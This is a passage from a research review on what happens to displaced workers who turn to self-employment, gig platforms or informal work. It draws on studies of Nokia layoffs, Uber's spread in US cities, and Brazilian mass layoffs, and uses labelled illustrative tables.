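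Some studies found that young workers also lost a lot. Davis and von Wachter found that men aged 21 to 30 lost 2.1 years of pay, more than any older group, because their pay had been low and they missed the raises that usually come early in a career. But this was only about 10 percent of their expected earnings over the next twenty years, while men aged 51 to 60 lost 24 percent of their expected earnings over ten. The timing of the job loss also mattered far more for young men, who lost 22 percent in a recession and about 8 percent in an expansion. Kogan and colleagues found that labour-saving technology hurt workers of all ages about equally, but their average includes people who kept their jobs, so losses among those who lost their jobs may still have differed by age.

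Having good alternative occupations may matter more than age itself. *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline* (Ek 2025) estimates how much worse off Swedish workers would be in their best alternative occupation. Routine workers with good alternatives were more likely to leave, and their wages later grew about as fast as those of similar people who had started in non-routine work. Specialists, whose alternatives were worse, mostly stayed, and their wages fell behind. Ek studied everyone in these occupations, so many of those who left had probably not been laid off.

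Retraining might give displaced specialists some of the same flexibility. In the April note, technology-displaced workers who took a vocational or technical course within three years of losing their job had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the next decade and were 10 points less likely to become unemployed again. They tended to move into more complex work that uses computers, according to Wallace's *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment*. Two points is about a fifth of the ten-year gap between these workers and people who were never displaced, or roughly $1,000 a year on a $50,000 salary. These figures may overstate the effect of the courses, because people who enrol may be healthier, more determined or better able to go without a wage for a while than people who do not.

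## How many displaced workers became self-employed, and did it pay?

Few displaced workers become self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024) covers 1.41 million Americans who lost long-held full-time wage jobs between 2021 and 2023 and were working again in January 2024. About 119,000 of them, or 8 percent, were self-employed or worked unpaid in a family business. At the five plants of the early 1960s, the share was 2 to 6 percent. Both counts cover layoffs whether or not technology caused them.

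The self-employed share in 2024 varied a great deal by the industry in which people had lost their jobs. It was 21 percent for leisure and hospitality, 14 percent for finance and 11 percent for professional and business services. Of the 215,000 people from manufacturing, only about 1,000 were working for themselves. Each respondent represents a few thousand people, so the manufacturing figure probably comes from one respondent, and the other shares are rough.

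A count taken in one month misses people who had started a business and already given it up, and it has no comparison group. *Technological progress and the dynamics of self-employment* (Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how many people become self-employed in a normal year. In 30 European countries between 2014 and 2019, about 1.1 percent of employees moved into self-employment from one year to the next. Among unemployed people, 2.5 percent became self-employed, but ten times as many took a wage job.

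Scandinavian registers cover everyone in the country, which allows a proper comparison. In a 2009 article in *Labour Economics*, Camilo von Greiff found that losing a job when a workplace closed almost doubled a Swedish worker's chance of becoming self-employed in the following year. *The Aftermath of a Superstar Firm Collapse* (Barrios-Fernández, Harju and colleagues, 2024) cites Norwegian research that also found people were more likely to start a business after losing a job. Doubling a rate of about 1 percent adds only one worker in a hundred, so job loss can be an important cause of self-employment even though few displaced workers become self-employed.

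### Necessity and opportunity

Researchers seldom know why someone started a business, so they infer the motive from something they can observe. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When automation hits jobs*, treat incorporated businesses, which are legally separate from their owners, as opportunity self-employment and unincorporated ones as necessity self-employment. Luque and Jones (2016), in *Differences in Self-employment Duration by Year of Entry & Pre-entry Wage-sector Attachment*, look at how many weeks the person worked in the year before becoming self-employed. Some German researchers look at whether the founder was laid off or quit.

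These rules can classify the same person differently. A plumber who leaves a good job to work alone, without forming a company, counts as a necessity case by legal form but an opportunity case by the German rule. The classifications are reversed for an engineer who loses her job, forms a company and hires three people.

Whether someone has employees is easier to observe, and it matters more to anyone hoping that displaced workers will create jobs. In 2019 the European Union had almost 23 million solo self-employed people, 72 percent of all its self-employed. Few solo businesses grow. In the European data, 5 percent of solo workers had taken on an employee a year later, while 8 percent had moved to a wage job. Of the self-employed who had employees, 11 percent had none a year later.

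### Workers with specialised skills

Patel (2024), in *Out of the frying pan into the fire*, used the American displaced-worker surveys from 1986 to 2020 and found that people whose old occupations needed more specialised skills were more likely to become self-employed. Those who became self-employed lost more of their earnings than those who found wage jobs.

This is plausibly because specialists have fewer employers to choose from. A bookkeeper can apply to almost any firm, but someone who repaired one kind of printing press may have to choose between an unskilled job and selling repairs directly to the few shops that still need them. *Human capital and the re‐employment of retrenchment labor in urban China* reports a similar pattern among workers laid off in Chinese cities in the late 1990s. Those with more experience specific to their sector were more likely to be self-employed than to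 work for someone else. More education raised the chance of finding a job and lowered the chance of self-employment.

The evidence is less clear on whether founders did better by staying close to their old industry. According to Patel's abstract, losses were larger for people who started businesses in industries further from their old one, but according to the plain-language summary printed with it, they were smaller. The abstract's version better fits the Pennsylvania records, in which workers who left manufacturing lost about twice as much as those who stayed.

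The larger losses do not prove that self-employment was a mistake. Suppose a worker who used to earn $50,000 can find only a $30,000 job, so she starts a business instead and makes $34,000. Most of her former colleagues find jobs paying $42,000. She has lost twice as much as they have, but she earns $4,000 more than she would have in the job she turned down. To measure how self-employment affected her income, a researcher would need to know what that job paid, which surveys do not record.

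### Workers exposed to automation

Bachmann and colleagues studied all wage workers, including those who kept their jobs. They measured exposure to labour-saving technology by how routine an occupation's tasks are. They measured exposure to technology that helps workers do more with an index of how far advances in artificial intelligence overlap with the abilities an occupation needs.

Employees in occupations with more routine manual work were less likely to become self-employed. An increase of one standard deviation in routine manual work lowered their yearly chance of becoming self-employed without employees by about 18 percent, and their chance of starting a business with employees by 25 percent. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average occupation and one more routine than five-sixths of the others. An equivalent increase in exposure to AI raised the chance of becoming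 self-employed without employees by about 12 percent. It also raised the chance that someone already working this way would return to a wage job by 7 percent, though the evidence for this is weaker.

Economic theory does not predict whether routine workers are more likely to become self-employed. Their worse prospects as employees should push them towards it, but they also tend to have less money to invest, fewer business contacts and less management experience. In Europe these obstacles seem to have had the stronger effect. For AI, the increase in solo self-employment was clear only among people with little education and those outside the top fifth of earners, so Bachmann and colleagues suspect that many of these workers had poor alternatives.

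This finding and Patel's can both be true, because Patel compared displaced workers with one another, while most of the Europeans had not lost a job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 1,000 routine employees lose their jobs in a year and 4 of those start businesses, while 5 of the other 960 quit to start one. Among 1,000 people in less routine work, 20 lose their jobs and 1 of them starts a business, while 10 of the other 980 quit to start one. More routine workers become self-employed after losing a job (4 compared with 1), but fewer become self-employed overall (9 compared with 11).

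Specialised work also differs from routine work. A toolmaker has specialised skills that are hard to automate and that he can sell to customers, while an assembly worker's job may be highly routine and worth little without the assembly line. The European surveys were annual, so someone who lost a job in spring, was still unemployed at the next interview and opened a shop that winter would count as having moved from a job to unemployment.

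Kim and colleagues found a different result for the United States, using monthly surveys of private-sector employees from 2015 to 2023. They measured each occupation's risk of automation with forecasts by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. Workers in high-risk occupations were more likely to become unemployed and more likely to move into unincorporated self-employment, but no more likely to start an incorporated business. The link between automation risk and self-employment was especially strong early in the pandemic.

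On average, 0.3 percent of these employees moved into unincorporated self-employment each month. Kim and colleagues report that one standard deviation of extra automation risk raised this rate by about a quarter, which looks too high. Their risk index runs from nearly 0 to 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.37, and the estimate seems to describe the effect of moving from a job with almost no risk to one almost certain to be automated. If so, one standard deviation would raise the rate by about a tenth.

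Nearly all of the increase in self-employment was among men. Unemployment rose at least as much for women in high-risk occupations, but they were hardly more likely to become self-employed. Kim and colleagues attribute this to women's greater aversion to risk, which the survey does not measure. Another possible explanation is that men in manual jobs had skills that households would pay for, such as building or driving.

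Looking at industrial robots alone, unincorporated self-employment was again more common among exposed American workers, the opposite of the European result for routine manual jobs. American employers can lay people off more easily, whereas German car plants kept many workers whose tasks robots had taken over. The monthly American interviews also record short spells of self-employment that a yearly interview would miss. Each month, 0.43 percent of the American employees moved into self-employment, incorporated or unincorporated. If all those moves had lasted, about 5 percent of employees would have become self-employed each year, nearly five times the European rate. Many of the moves must have been brief, or people may have described the same work differently from one month to the next.

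The two studies disagree about AI as well. Americans exposed to AI were less likely to enter unincorporated self-employment, although this was clear on only one of the two measures of exposure. Both studies found that exposed workers were less likely to become unemployed. Both measures of AI exposure are based on what the technology could do before chatbots were widely used.

### Nokia's engineers

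Nokia's former staff were better placed to start businesses than almost any other group of displaced workers. In 2007 Nokia sold half of the world's mobile phones and employed about 23,000 people in Finland. By 2013 it employed about 5,000 there, because it could not compete with the iPhone and Android phones. Rivals' technology destroyed these jobs, but no machine took over the work, so this was not technological displacement in the strict sense.

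Barrios-Fernández and colleagues used Finnish registers to follow about 11,800 people who left Nokia, some voluntarily, during seven rounds of layoffs between 2009 and 2012. They compared these workers with similar people who lost jobs at other Finnish firms at about the same time, so the differences show how Nokia's workers fared relative to other displaced workers, not how displacement itself affected them.

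Three years after the layoffs, 9 percent of the Nokia workers with a degree were running their own businesses, compared with 3 percent of those without a degree and 3 to 4 percent of the comparison workers. Even so, 15 percent of the Nokia graduates were unemployed and another 6 percent were out of the labour force.

Money probably explains part of the difference. Nokia typically paid 6 to 18 months' salary to people who agreed to leave, and from 2011 it also offered start-up grants. Graduates who left before the grants existed were 3.5 percentage points more likely to found a firm than similar workers from elsewhere. The grants seem to have added another 1.9 points, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

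Barrios-Fernández and colleagues conclude that founding firms softened the losses from the layoffs, but their income figures give this only limited support. Nokia's workers earned about €53,000 a year before the layoffs, against €49,000 in the comparison group, and five years afterwards the two groups had similar incomes. The graduates' incomes fell further behind than those of less educated workers, although the graduates had founded far more firms. These are averages over everyone who left, so the founders could have done better or worse.

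The firms were fairly ordinary. About 60 percent had closed after eight years, compared with about half of the firms founded by other displaced workers or by Finns in general. The survivors had similar revenue and productivity to other surviving firms, and averaged just over four employees. The researchers identified 362 firms founded by displaced Nokia workers. If 40 percent lasted eight years, they would have provided roughly 600 jobs by then, compared with the 11,800 people who had left.

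### How soon people gave up

The best American evidence on how long self-employment lasts comes from the Census Bureau, where Luque and Jones linked survey answers to tax records. They followed people who became self-employed in each year from 2005 to 2009, excluding incorporated businesses, until 2013. Of those who started in 2005, during an economic boom, 54 percent were still self-employed five years later, compared with 44 percent of those who started in 2009, when jobs were very scarce. People who started in 2008 did not clearly quit faster than those who started in the boom, once the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar differences.

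People who had worked little before becoming self-employed were also more likely to give it up. Among those who started in 2008, about 20 percent of people who had worked less than 13 weeks in the previous year quit in 2010, compared with 15 percent of those who had worked at least 40 weeks. People who had worked steadily before mostly returned to wage jobs. After one year, 13 to 17 percent of them had done so, and 5 to 6 percent had no recorded work. Those who had worked little before were more likely to end up without work than in a wage job.

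This is good evidence that self-employment often fails people who have been out of work for a long time, but weaker evidence about displaced workers. A woman who lost her job in November and started a business in January would have worked more than 40 weeks in the previous year, so she would count as having entered by choice. The group with few weeks of work also includes former students and people close to retirement.

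Luque and Jones summarise studies from other countries that address the question more directly. In Spain, previously unemployed people were more likely to give up self-employment. In Germany, people who started a business after a layoff earned less than those who had left a job voluntarily to start one. A separate German study found that laid-off founders also gave up sooner, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for whether founders had trained in the relevant profession.

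Staying in business doesn't always mean success. Many solo workers in Europe have little or no unemployment insurance, and Bachmann and colleagues suggest that some keep going on very low earnings because closing the business would leave them with no income.

### What the self-employed really earn

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics compares displaced workers' old and new earnings only for those who moved from one full-time wage job to another, so its figures leave out the self-employed. To include them, researchers have to decide what counts as self-employment income and whether to trust the amounts workers report.

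Tax records miss many self-employed people. Luque and Jones looked at people who called themselves self-employed in a Census survey and whose tax returns they could find. Only 66 to 69 percent had filed a form for self-employment income. Some of the rest were presumably hiding their earnings. Others may have been employees who misunderstood the question, and owners of incorporated businesses report their income on different forms.

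Severance payments and start-up grants can inflate displaced workers' income figures. Finland taxed Nokia's severance payments and grants as earned income, so former Nokia workers' taxable income rose by 17 percent relative to other displaced workers just after they left. Data from that period alone would give the misleading impression that they gained financially from losing their jobs.

Even an accurately reported profit can't be compared directly with a wage. American employees pay 7.65 percent of their wages in payroll tax and their employers match it, while self-employed people pay both halves, on slightly less than their full profit. Many employers also contribute to health insurance and a pension. The table uses invented numbers for someone who replaces a $50,000 job with a business that earns a $48,000 profit.

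| | Old job | Own business |
|---|---|---|
| Wage or sales | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Business costs, such as a van and tools | none | $12,000 |
| Wage or profit | $50,000 | $48,000 |
| Payroll tax paid by the worker | $3,825 | $6,782 |
| Health insurance and pension that the employer used to pay for | none | $9,000 |
| Left over before income tax | $46,175 | $32,218 |

The worker's profit from self-employment is 4 percent less than her old wage. The loss rises to 30 percent once she pays for the same insurance and pension as before. If she goes without them, she has more to spend now but bears the cost when she falls ill or retires.

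Underreporting has the opposite effect. In a 2014 article in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, Erik Hurst, Geng Li and Benjamin Pugsley compared the spending of self-employed Americans with that of wage earners who reported the same income. They estimated that the self-employed understate their income in household surveys by about 25 percent. If the woman in the table had understated her profit by that much, she would really have made $64,000. If she had also hidden the extra $16,000 from the tax authorities, she would have had about $48,200 left over, slightly more than in her old job.

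So the larger losses that Patel found among the self-employed could be too high because people hid income, or too low because the figures leave out lost benefits. Which error is larger probably varies by trade, since a house painter paid in cash can hide far more than a consultant whose clients report every payment. Displaced workers who hide income will also usually get a smaller pension later, because American public pensions depend on reported earnings.

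## Has gig work become the fallback after a layoff?

Driving or delivering for an app takes far less money and preparation than starting a business, and many Americans try it when their income falls. Snow's *When everybody becomes a gig worker* reports that about one in five workers who had lost a job, taken a pay cut or had their hours reduced in the previous two years had turned to gig work, according to Federal Reserve data that Goldman Sachs cited in late 2025. That share is well above the 8 percent of re-employed displaced workers whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics found working for themselves, partly because the Federal Reserve data cover any gig work over two years, including work by people who still had jobs.

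### How many people do platform work

The most complete count comes from forms that American companies send to the tax authority, listing what they paid each contractor. In *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023*, Garin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) used the forms from more than 90 platforms that arrange paid work. About 5.6 million people received money from these platforms in 2023, three times as many as in 2019. Most of them drove passengers or made deliveries. Surveys can give larger numbers because some also count people who sell used goods or mow a neighbour's lawn (Garin, 2024).

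The number of people who reported income from other contract work on their tax returns fell 11.5 percent from 2018 to 2023. Nearly all of the decline was among people with annual profits below $15,000, so perhaps some low-earning freelancers switched to the apps. Contract work as a whole, including platform work, rose only from about 11 percent of the workforce to 11.3 percent over those years.

The count may overstate the growth in platform work because of a gap in the reporting rules. A company that pays contractors directly has to report anyone who earned $600 or more in a year, and most delivery companies do this. Ride-hailing companies say they only connect drivers with passengers, which puts them under the rules for payment processors. Those rules required a report only for people with more than $20,000 in payments and more than 200 transactions. Most large platforms reported everyone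 anyway until 2016, but from 2017 some stopped.

Garin and colleagues estimate that the federal count then missed nearly a million platform workers a year. They based this on Massachusetts and Vermont, which required platforms to report everyone who took in at least $600. Platform work in those states kept growing after 2016, while the national figures went flat. If the federal count missed a million drivers in 2019 and none in 2023, platform work roughly doubled over those four years instead of tripling. The count surely still missed some drivers in 2023, which would make the true growth larger. But a driver who switched from carrying passengers to delivering food in 2020 might have been counted for the first time without being new to platform work.

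Few people live on this income. In 2023, only about 530,000 platform workers reported a self-employment profit of $15,000 or more, roughly what a full-time job at the federal minimum wage pays. Just 55 percent filed a self-employment form. Some of the rest earned too little after expenses to have to file, and some probably should have filed but didn't. About 3.9 million of the 5.6 million platform workers, or 70 percent, also had a wage job at some point that year.

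Many of the 70 percent were topping up a wage, and Garin and colleagues put the share at around 85 percent before the pandemic. But some of the 70 percent may have turned to gig work as a fallback after a layoff. Annual tax records can't distinguish someone who drives on Saturdays from someone who was laid off in June and started driving in July, because both had a wage job and platform income in the same year.

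### Entry during the pandemic

The pandemic is a rough test of whether people who lose work turn to platforms. About 2.1 million people started platform work in 2020, and another 3.1 million in 2021. Garin and colleagues studied people who had only wage income in 2019. Industries where a larger share of these workers drew unemployment benefits in 2020 also had a larger share start platform work in the next two years. The same pattern held across age groups, with the youngest workers most likely both to claim benefits and to join a platform.

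This evidence is suggestive at best. Restaurant workers might be more willing than utility workers to deliver food in any year, and the records don't show whether a given person lost work before signing up. Demand for deliveries was also rising sharply because people were staying at home.

The number of platform workers kept growing slowly through 2023, though it should have fallen as the economy recovered if most of the new workers had been waiting for their old jobs to return. Many people evidently used the platforms for a short time, however, and others replaced them. Of about 3 million people with platform income in 2020, some 1.2 million had none in 2021.

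Official unemployment figures miss some of this work. Axios' *America's gig workers are hiding in plain sight* (2023) describes research by the economists Anat Bracha and Mary Burke, who asked people the official survey's questions and then asked further about casual work. Someone who does a few hours of paid work may answer that they have no job, because they don't think of it as one. The uncounted gig workers were disproportionately older and more likely to be disabled. So some older displaced workers whom surveys count as out of the labour force are probably earning a little.

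### What Uber's arrival changed for laid-off workers

The best causal evidence comes from the spread of Uber, which opened its basic service in about 120 US metropolitan areas at different times between 2012 and 2016. *Gig Labor* (Fos, Hamdi and colleagues, 2021) matches the opening dates with employers' layoff records, unemployment insurance payments and workers' credit histories.

The economists compared laid-off workers whose cars were new enough for Uber with those whose cars were too old. Comparing workers before and after Uber reached their city would not be enough, because Uber went to the largest cities first, and workers there might have been recovering faster anyway. The owners of a 14-year-old car and a 16-year-old car probably have similar finances, but only the first could drive for Uber. A local boom should help both, so if the owners of newer cars improved by more once Uber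 arrived, Uber is the likely reason.

The table shows the logic with invented numbers. It gives how many of every 1,000 laid-off workers draw unemployment benefits in a given month.

| | Car too old for Uber | Car new enough | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Uber arrives | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| After Uber arrives | 55 | 62 | 7 |

Claims fell by 8 per 1,000 among people who could drive for Uber and by 5 per 1,000 among people who couldn't. Something else in the city must have improved to explain the drop of 5, which leaves 3 per 1,000 to attribute to Uber. The actual calculation also adjusts for each worker's situation before the layoff.

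The estimates changed as the research progressed. *Gig-Labor* (Fos, Hamdi and colleagues, 2019), an early draft, compared people who had taken out a car loan or lease with people who had not, but the two groups also differed in ways other than the age of their cars. The *Journal of Financial Economics* published the final version in 2025, and the Foster School of Business reports its main results in *When the Gig Economy Becomes a Safety Net*.

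| Version | Less likely to draw unemployment benefits | Less debt | Fewer missed loan payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 draft, by car ownership | 4.8% | $544 | 2.9% |
| 2021 draft, by age of car | 3.8% | $789 | 3.8% |
| Published article, by age of car | 3.3% | $689 | 4.9% |

All three versions find small effects in the same direction. According to the Kelley School of Business at Indiana University, $689 is 0.9 percent of what the workers owed. In the 2019 draft, a layoff raised a car owner's chance of drawing benefits in any given month by 5.8 percentage points, and Uber's presence reduced that increase by 0.3 points.

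These figures are averages over everyone who could have driven, though, and most of them presumably never did. If one in ten drove and nobody else was affected, each driver would have owed nearly $7,000 less because of Uber. That is a lot for what is usually part-time income, so either more than a tenth drove or Uber's arrival also helped in some other way.

Several checks support the basic finding. The economists found no effect in the months before Uber arrived. In the 2019 draft, the effect was much weaker for people who leased their cars, whose contracts usually limit how far they can drive. It was stronger in states with less generous benefits. In January 2014 the maximum weekly benefit was $679 in Massachusetts and $235 in Mississippi, so a laid-off worker in Mississippi would have had more reason to look for an alternative. *Essays on Self-employment, the Gig Economy, and Labor Market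 Policy*, a doctoral dissertation, reaches a similar conclusion from a model of the American labour market, in which gig work is especially useful to unemployed people who don't qualify for benefits.

The study can't show who drove for Uber, because the company supplied only its opening dates. Jordan Nickerson, one of the economists, told the Foster School that they could see an effect but not properly measure its size. They also couldn't tell whether people owed less because Uber earnings paid their bills or because they spent less. Uber might also have caused some of the layoffs. A taxi company that closed when Uber arrived would have laid off drivers with suitable cars, who could go straight to Uber without claiming benefits. Uber would then look like a safety net in the results when it had replaced one driving job with another.

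The layoffs also had many causes, possibly including technology, and nearly all happened while the economy was growing. The results are therefore a guide to how a machine operator or typist might get through the first months without a wage if other employers are hiring.

### Income now and income later

The Uber effects also appeared among people who found a formal job with another employer within a year, which suggests that many used driving as temporary work between jobs. But the main results cover debt and benefits, so they don't show whether the next job paid less than it would have without Uber.

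Emilie Jackson, a Michigan State University economist who helped produce the tax count, has used American tax records to study the years after unemployment. According to Fos and colleagues' summary of a 2019 version of her work, access to gig work raised income after one year among people drawing unemployment insurance, but two to four years later their income was below the expected level. Jackson interprets this as a sign that some people gave up on returning to traditional jobs.

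This invented example shows how both effects can apply to the same person. Two people lose their jobs, and both could eventually find another that pays $45,000 a year. One searches full-time and finds it after six months. The other earns $2,200 a month driving and takes 18 months to find it. The table leaves out unemployment benefits.

| | Searched full-time | Drove for 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| First year | $22,500 | $26,400 |
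| Second year | $45,000 | $35,700 |
| Two years together | $67,500 | $62,100 |

The driver is $3,900 ahead of the other worker after one year but $5,400 behind after two. If driving had not slowed the search and the driver had found the job after six months, the driver would have been $13,200 ahead. The outcome therefore depends mostly on how long, if at all, gig work delays a return to better-paid work.

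In the example, the gap stops growing once the driver finds a job. Jackson's shortfall was still there in the fourth year, so some people probably stayed in gig work for several years or restarted their careers on lower pay. The studies may not conflict, because Jackson followed only people who drew benefits, while Fos and colleagues also included laid-off workers who never claimed them. A lower income is not always a worse outcome, since a parent might prefer driving for 25 hours a week to a full-time job, but people who had just lost full-time work probably didn't all suddenly start to prefer that.

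Tax records give some evidence that the change lasts. Kawano and LaLumia found that households' self-employment income rose after unemployment and stayed higher for several years. The amounts were modest. Unemployment insurance replaced about 32 percent of a household's lost wages, and all other non-wage income combined, including self-employment, replaced another 9 percent.

The effect of gig work on wage jobs seems to depend on whether it is the main income or a side income. In *Business Income Dynamics and Labor Market Fluidity*, Hyatt, Murray and Sandusky (2021) linked Americans' wages to their business income, which includes gig earnings and the profits of other small businesses. People who got most of their earnings from a business held fewer wage jobs as a result, while people who only supplemented a wage did not seem to give up second wage jobs to do it. That fits the idea that occasional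 driving does little harm to a career and full-time driving may do more, although some people must have relied on a business because nobody would hire them.

People moved in and out of business income quickly. Each year, the number of new sole proprietors equaled 38 to 52 percent of the average number in business, and about as many stopped. In years when people had business income, they worked in about 0.43 more industries than in years when they had only wages. Hyatt and colleagues take this as evidence that most were doing a new kind of work rather than being relabelled as contractors by their employers.

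Older workers may earn slightly less after taking up gig work. The Global Risk Institute's *Impact of Gig Work on Earnings and Retirement Readiness for Canadians* used tax data on people aged 50 to 59 and defined gig workers as those with less than $30,000 a year in self-employment income. Men's total earnings typically fell by 3 percent over the first three years after they took up gig work, while women's held steady. Many of these people had not lost a job, so the figures probably understate what a laid-off worker of 55 would lose.

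### What happens to pay when more people join

American hiring slowed in 2025, and people worked more hours on gig platforms. Goldman Sachs found that gig work grew most in the areas where payroll growth had slowed, according to the financial news service Benzinga, as one would expect if people were using it as a fallback. According to Snow, the bank also found that people who move into gig jobs typically earn 50 to 65 percent of their previous hourly pay. Someone who used to earn $25 an hour would make $12.50 to $16.25, without health insurance or a pension.

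Gig drivers' pay can fall further as more people join, because a platform that accepts nearly everyone divides the same trips among more drivers, and each spends more time waiting. Hand spinners who crowded into handweaving lowered weavers' pay in much the same way. An ordinary employer with too many applicants turns most of them away, so the surplus workers stay unemployed and the wages of existing staff change slowly.

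The shift to gig work has gone furthest in China. Snow reports that the number of ride-hailing drivers there tripled between 2020 and 2024 while the number of rides grew by 60 percent, so rides per driver fell by about half. This doesn't necessarily mean that earnings halved, because many of the new drivers may work only occasionally, as most American platform workers do. But delivery riders were earning about $1 an order and routinely working 14 hours a day, and some cities had begun warning job seekers to stay away.

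*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a long-run study of Uber in Britain, also identified an oversupply of drivers. It supports better pay for them but acknowledges that Uber might respond by removing some drivers from the platform. This makes it hard to improve gig work as a fallback, since its main advantage to someone who has just been laid off is that almost anyone can start.

Gig workers' costs make their pay hard to judge, and a driver who looks only at the weekly payment from the app will overestimate what the work earns. In a 2025 Human Rights Watch survey of gig workers in Texas, median earnings after petrol, car maintenance and phone bills were $5.12 an hour, about 30 percent below the federal minimum wage. The organisation campaigns on the issue, and its sample may have included more dissatisfied workers than usual.

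Gig work is also least dependable when layoffs are most common. During the 2020 downturn, the economist David Autor told MIT's business school that he hesitated to call Uber a safety net because Uber and Lyft had shrunk much more than other sectors. "If it's an actual safety net it needs to be available all the time," he said. According to city records, Chicago had about 60 percent fewer ride-hailing drivers at the end of 2020 than a year earlier, and still 20 percent fewer in 2024.

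Deliveries grew enough in 2020 to more than make up for the drop in rides nationally, but they grew because people were staying home, which most recessions don't cause. Goldman Sachs expects demand for both rides and deliveries to fall in an ordinary downturn, and doubts that the platforms could then support large numbers of laid-off workers.

The evidence from earlier recessions is a little more encouraging. Hyatt and colleagues found that people kept taking up business income at a fairly steady rate during the recessions of 2001 and 2007 to 2009, while hiring for wage jobs fell sharply. The share of people with business income and no wages rose after each recession and did not return to its earlier level. However, those businesses ranged from plumbing to consulting, and not all of their owners depended on one or two apps for customers.

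A driver who loses gig work usually has no second fallback, because contractors don't pay into state unemployment insurance and normally can't claim it. During the pandemic, the federal government extended benefits to them. Garin and colleagues estimate that this led about 26,000 people, or 1 percent of those who relied mainly on platform work, to stop doing it, while millions of others were starting.

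## Where do displaced workers go in countries with large informal economies?

In much of Latin America and Asia, jobs without unemployment insurance or an employer's pension are common. Displaced factory workers often take these jobs because they cannot afford to keep looking for something better. Mexico has no national unemployment insurance. Brazil pays benefits only to dismissed employees who had a registered job, and for at most five months.

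Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Brazilian welder loses his job and has enough savings to support his family for two months. Finding another registered job at 2,000 reais a month would take six months of full-time searching. Mending gates for neighbours would bring in 1,100 reais a month straight away but leave no time to search. Searching would put him ahead after a little over a year, but his savings would run out before he found a job, so he mends gates. Scarelli and Margolis (2025), in *Understanding self-employment in Brazil*, consider whether Brazilians can afford to search for jobs. They note that self-employed people in developing countries are more likely than other workers to be among the poorest, and much more likely to be informal.

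A labour force survey would count the welder as employed, so a low unemployment rate is a poor guide to how displaced workers are doing. *The impact of Robots in Latin America* (Brambilla, César and colleagues, 2023) gives the following averages from household surveys for 2004. Incomes are monthly, in 2011 dollars adjusted for local prices.

| | Argentina | Brazil | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 12.3% | 9.8% | 3.8% |
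| Wage workers without pension rights | 47.3% | 30.6% | 53.7% |
| Formal wage | $941 | $651 | $871 |
| Self-employment income | $669 | $573 | $581 |
| Informal wage | $482 | $322 | $516 |

Mexico had the lowest unemployment and the most informal wage work. Argentina, just out of a financial collapse, had high levels of both.

### Brazilian workers after mass layoffs

Brazil keeps records of every registered job and of most business owners. Dal-Ri (2024), in *Job Loss and the Distributional Effects of Self-Employment Spells*, linked these records to find out how many people registered as self-employed after a mass layoff. The layoffs took place at workplaces with at least 50 staff that shed 30 percent or more within a year. They had all kinds of causes, so this is evidence on displacement in general. Dal-Ri paired each displaced worker with someone of the same age, pay, industry, state and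 length of service who had not lost a job in that layoff. The comparison workers could still lose their jobs later, which avoids much of the bias that Krolikowski described.

In 2009 a new law made it much easier to register as self-employed. Anyone with no more than one employee could register online and pay a flat tax of about 50 reais a month in return for sickness, maternity and pension rights. Opening an ordinary business still took 83 days in 2013. The table shows how many percentage points a layoff added to a worker's chance of registering as self-employed that year or the next.

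| | Laid off in 2007–2008 | Laid off in 2012–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Lowest-paid quarter | about zero | 0.57 |
| High-paid workers | 0.79 | 1.54 |

The gap between low-paid and high-paid workers' rates grew from about 0.8 points to about 1.0, even though the low-paid workers' rate rose from zero to a little over a third of the high-paid workers' rate. Dal-Ri describes this rise as closing a third of the gap.

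Even after the law, a layoff led only about 16 in every 1,000 workers to register over two years (0.67 percentage points in the year of the layoff and 0.91 in the next). As in rich countries, few displaced workers took this route. Most self-employment in Brazil was outside these records. About 23 percent of the active workforce worked for themselves between 2003 and 2009. Dal-Ri cites research by Rocha and de Farias, who found that the law brought existing self-employed people onto the register without increasing their total number, so some of the low-paid workers who registered after 2012 would probably have worked for themselves anyway, off the books. *Can a formalization program create dynamic entrepreneurs?* (Finamor, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) found that people who used the simple form had less education, lower earnings and less work experience than other founders, which suggests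 that many of them started out of necessity.

Of the displaced workers in the study who opened no business, 82 percent later found another registered wage job. Those who became self-employed were 66 to 68 percentage points less likely to do so (63 to 65 in the paper's abstract), and those who did return to registered wage work took about 1.4 years longer. The gap in likelihood was smaller for people who lost their jobs in 2012 or 2013, at 52 points for users of the simple form.

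Dal-Ri does not claim that self-employment kept people out of wage jobs, and some may have preferred working for themselves. The study also counts only businesses that opened before the owner found a new wage job, which widens the gap between workers with and without a business. Someone who found work within a month had hardly any time to open a business first, so nearly all the people who returned fastest are in the group without one.

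High-paid workers who returned to wage jobs without a period of self-employment lost about 25 percent of their earnings. Those who had been self-employed earned about 11 percent less than that group. Low-paid workers lost almost nothing, whether or not they had been self-employed. Their old wages were already close to the legal minimum, so a new registered employer could not pay them much less. An unregistered employer could, but the data do not include those jobs.

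A later paper, *What Does it Take to Be a Business Owner?* (Dal-Ri, 2024), found that about 60 percent of the businesses that displaced workers started lasted five years, the same share as for people who had quit a job to start one. But keeping a business registered under the simple form costs so little that owners have little reason to close it officially, so some of these businesses probably existed only on paper.

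Other Brazilian studies found lasting losses after mass layoffs. One chapter of *Essays in Applied Microeconomics* reports that displaced workers' wages were about 23 percent below those of similar workers after one year and 18 percent after three. Imds, a Brazilian research institute, reports that laid-off university graduates were still about 20 percentage points less likely than similar people to have a formal job in the fifth year. The gap was above 25 points for workers who had spent more than 15 years at one company.

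### Robots in Latin America

Nobody counts the robots in each Brazilian state or Mexican city, so Brambilla and colleagues estimated each district's exposure from its mix of industries, as Autor and colleagues did for Chinese imports. For example, if car plants have 10 robots per thousand workers nationally and other industries have none, a district with a fifth of its jobs in car plants has an exposure of 2 robots per thousand workers. Firms may buy more robots when business is good, which would hide job losses, so the economists used only the growth in exposure that they could predict from robot use in the same industries in Europe.

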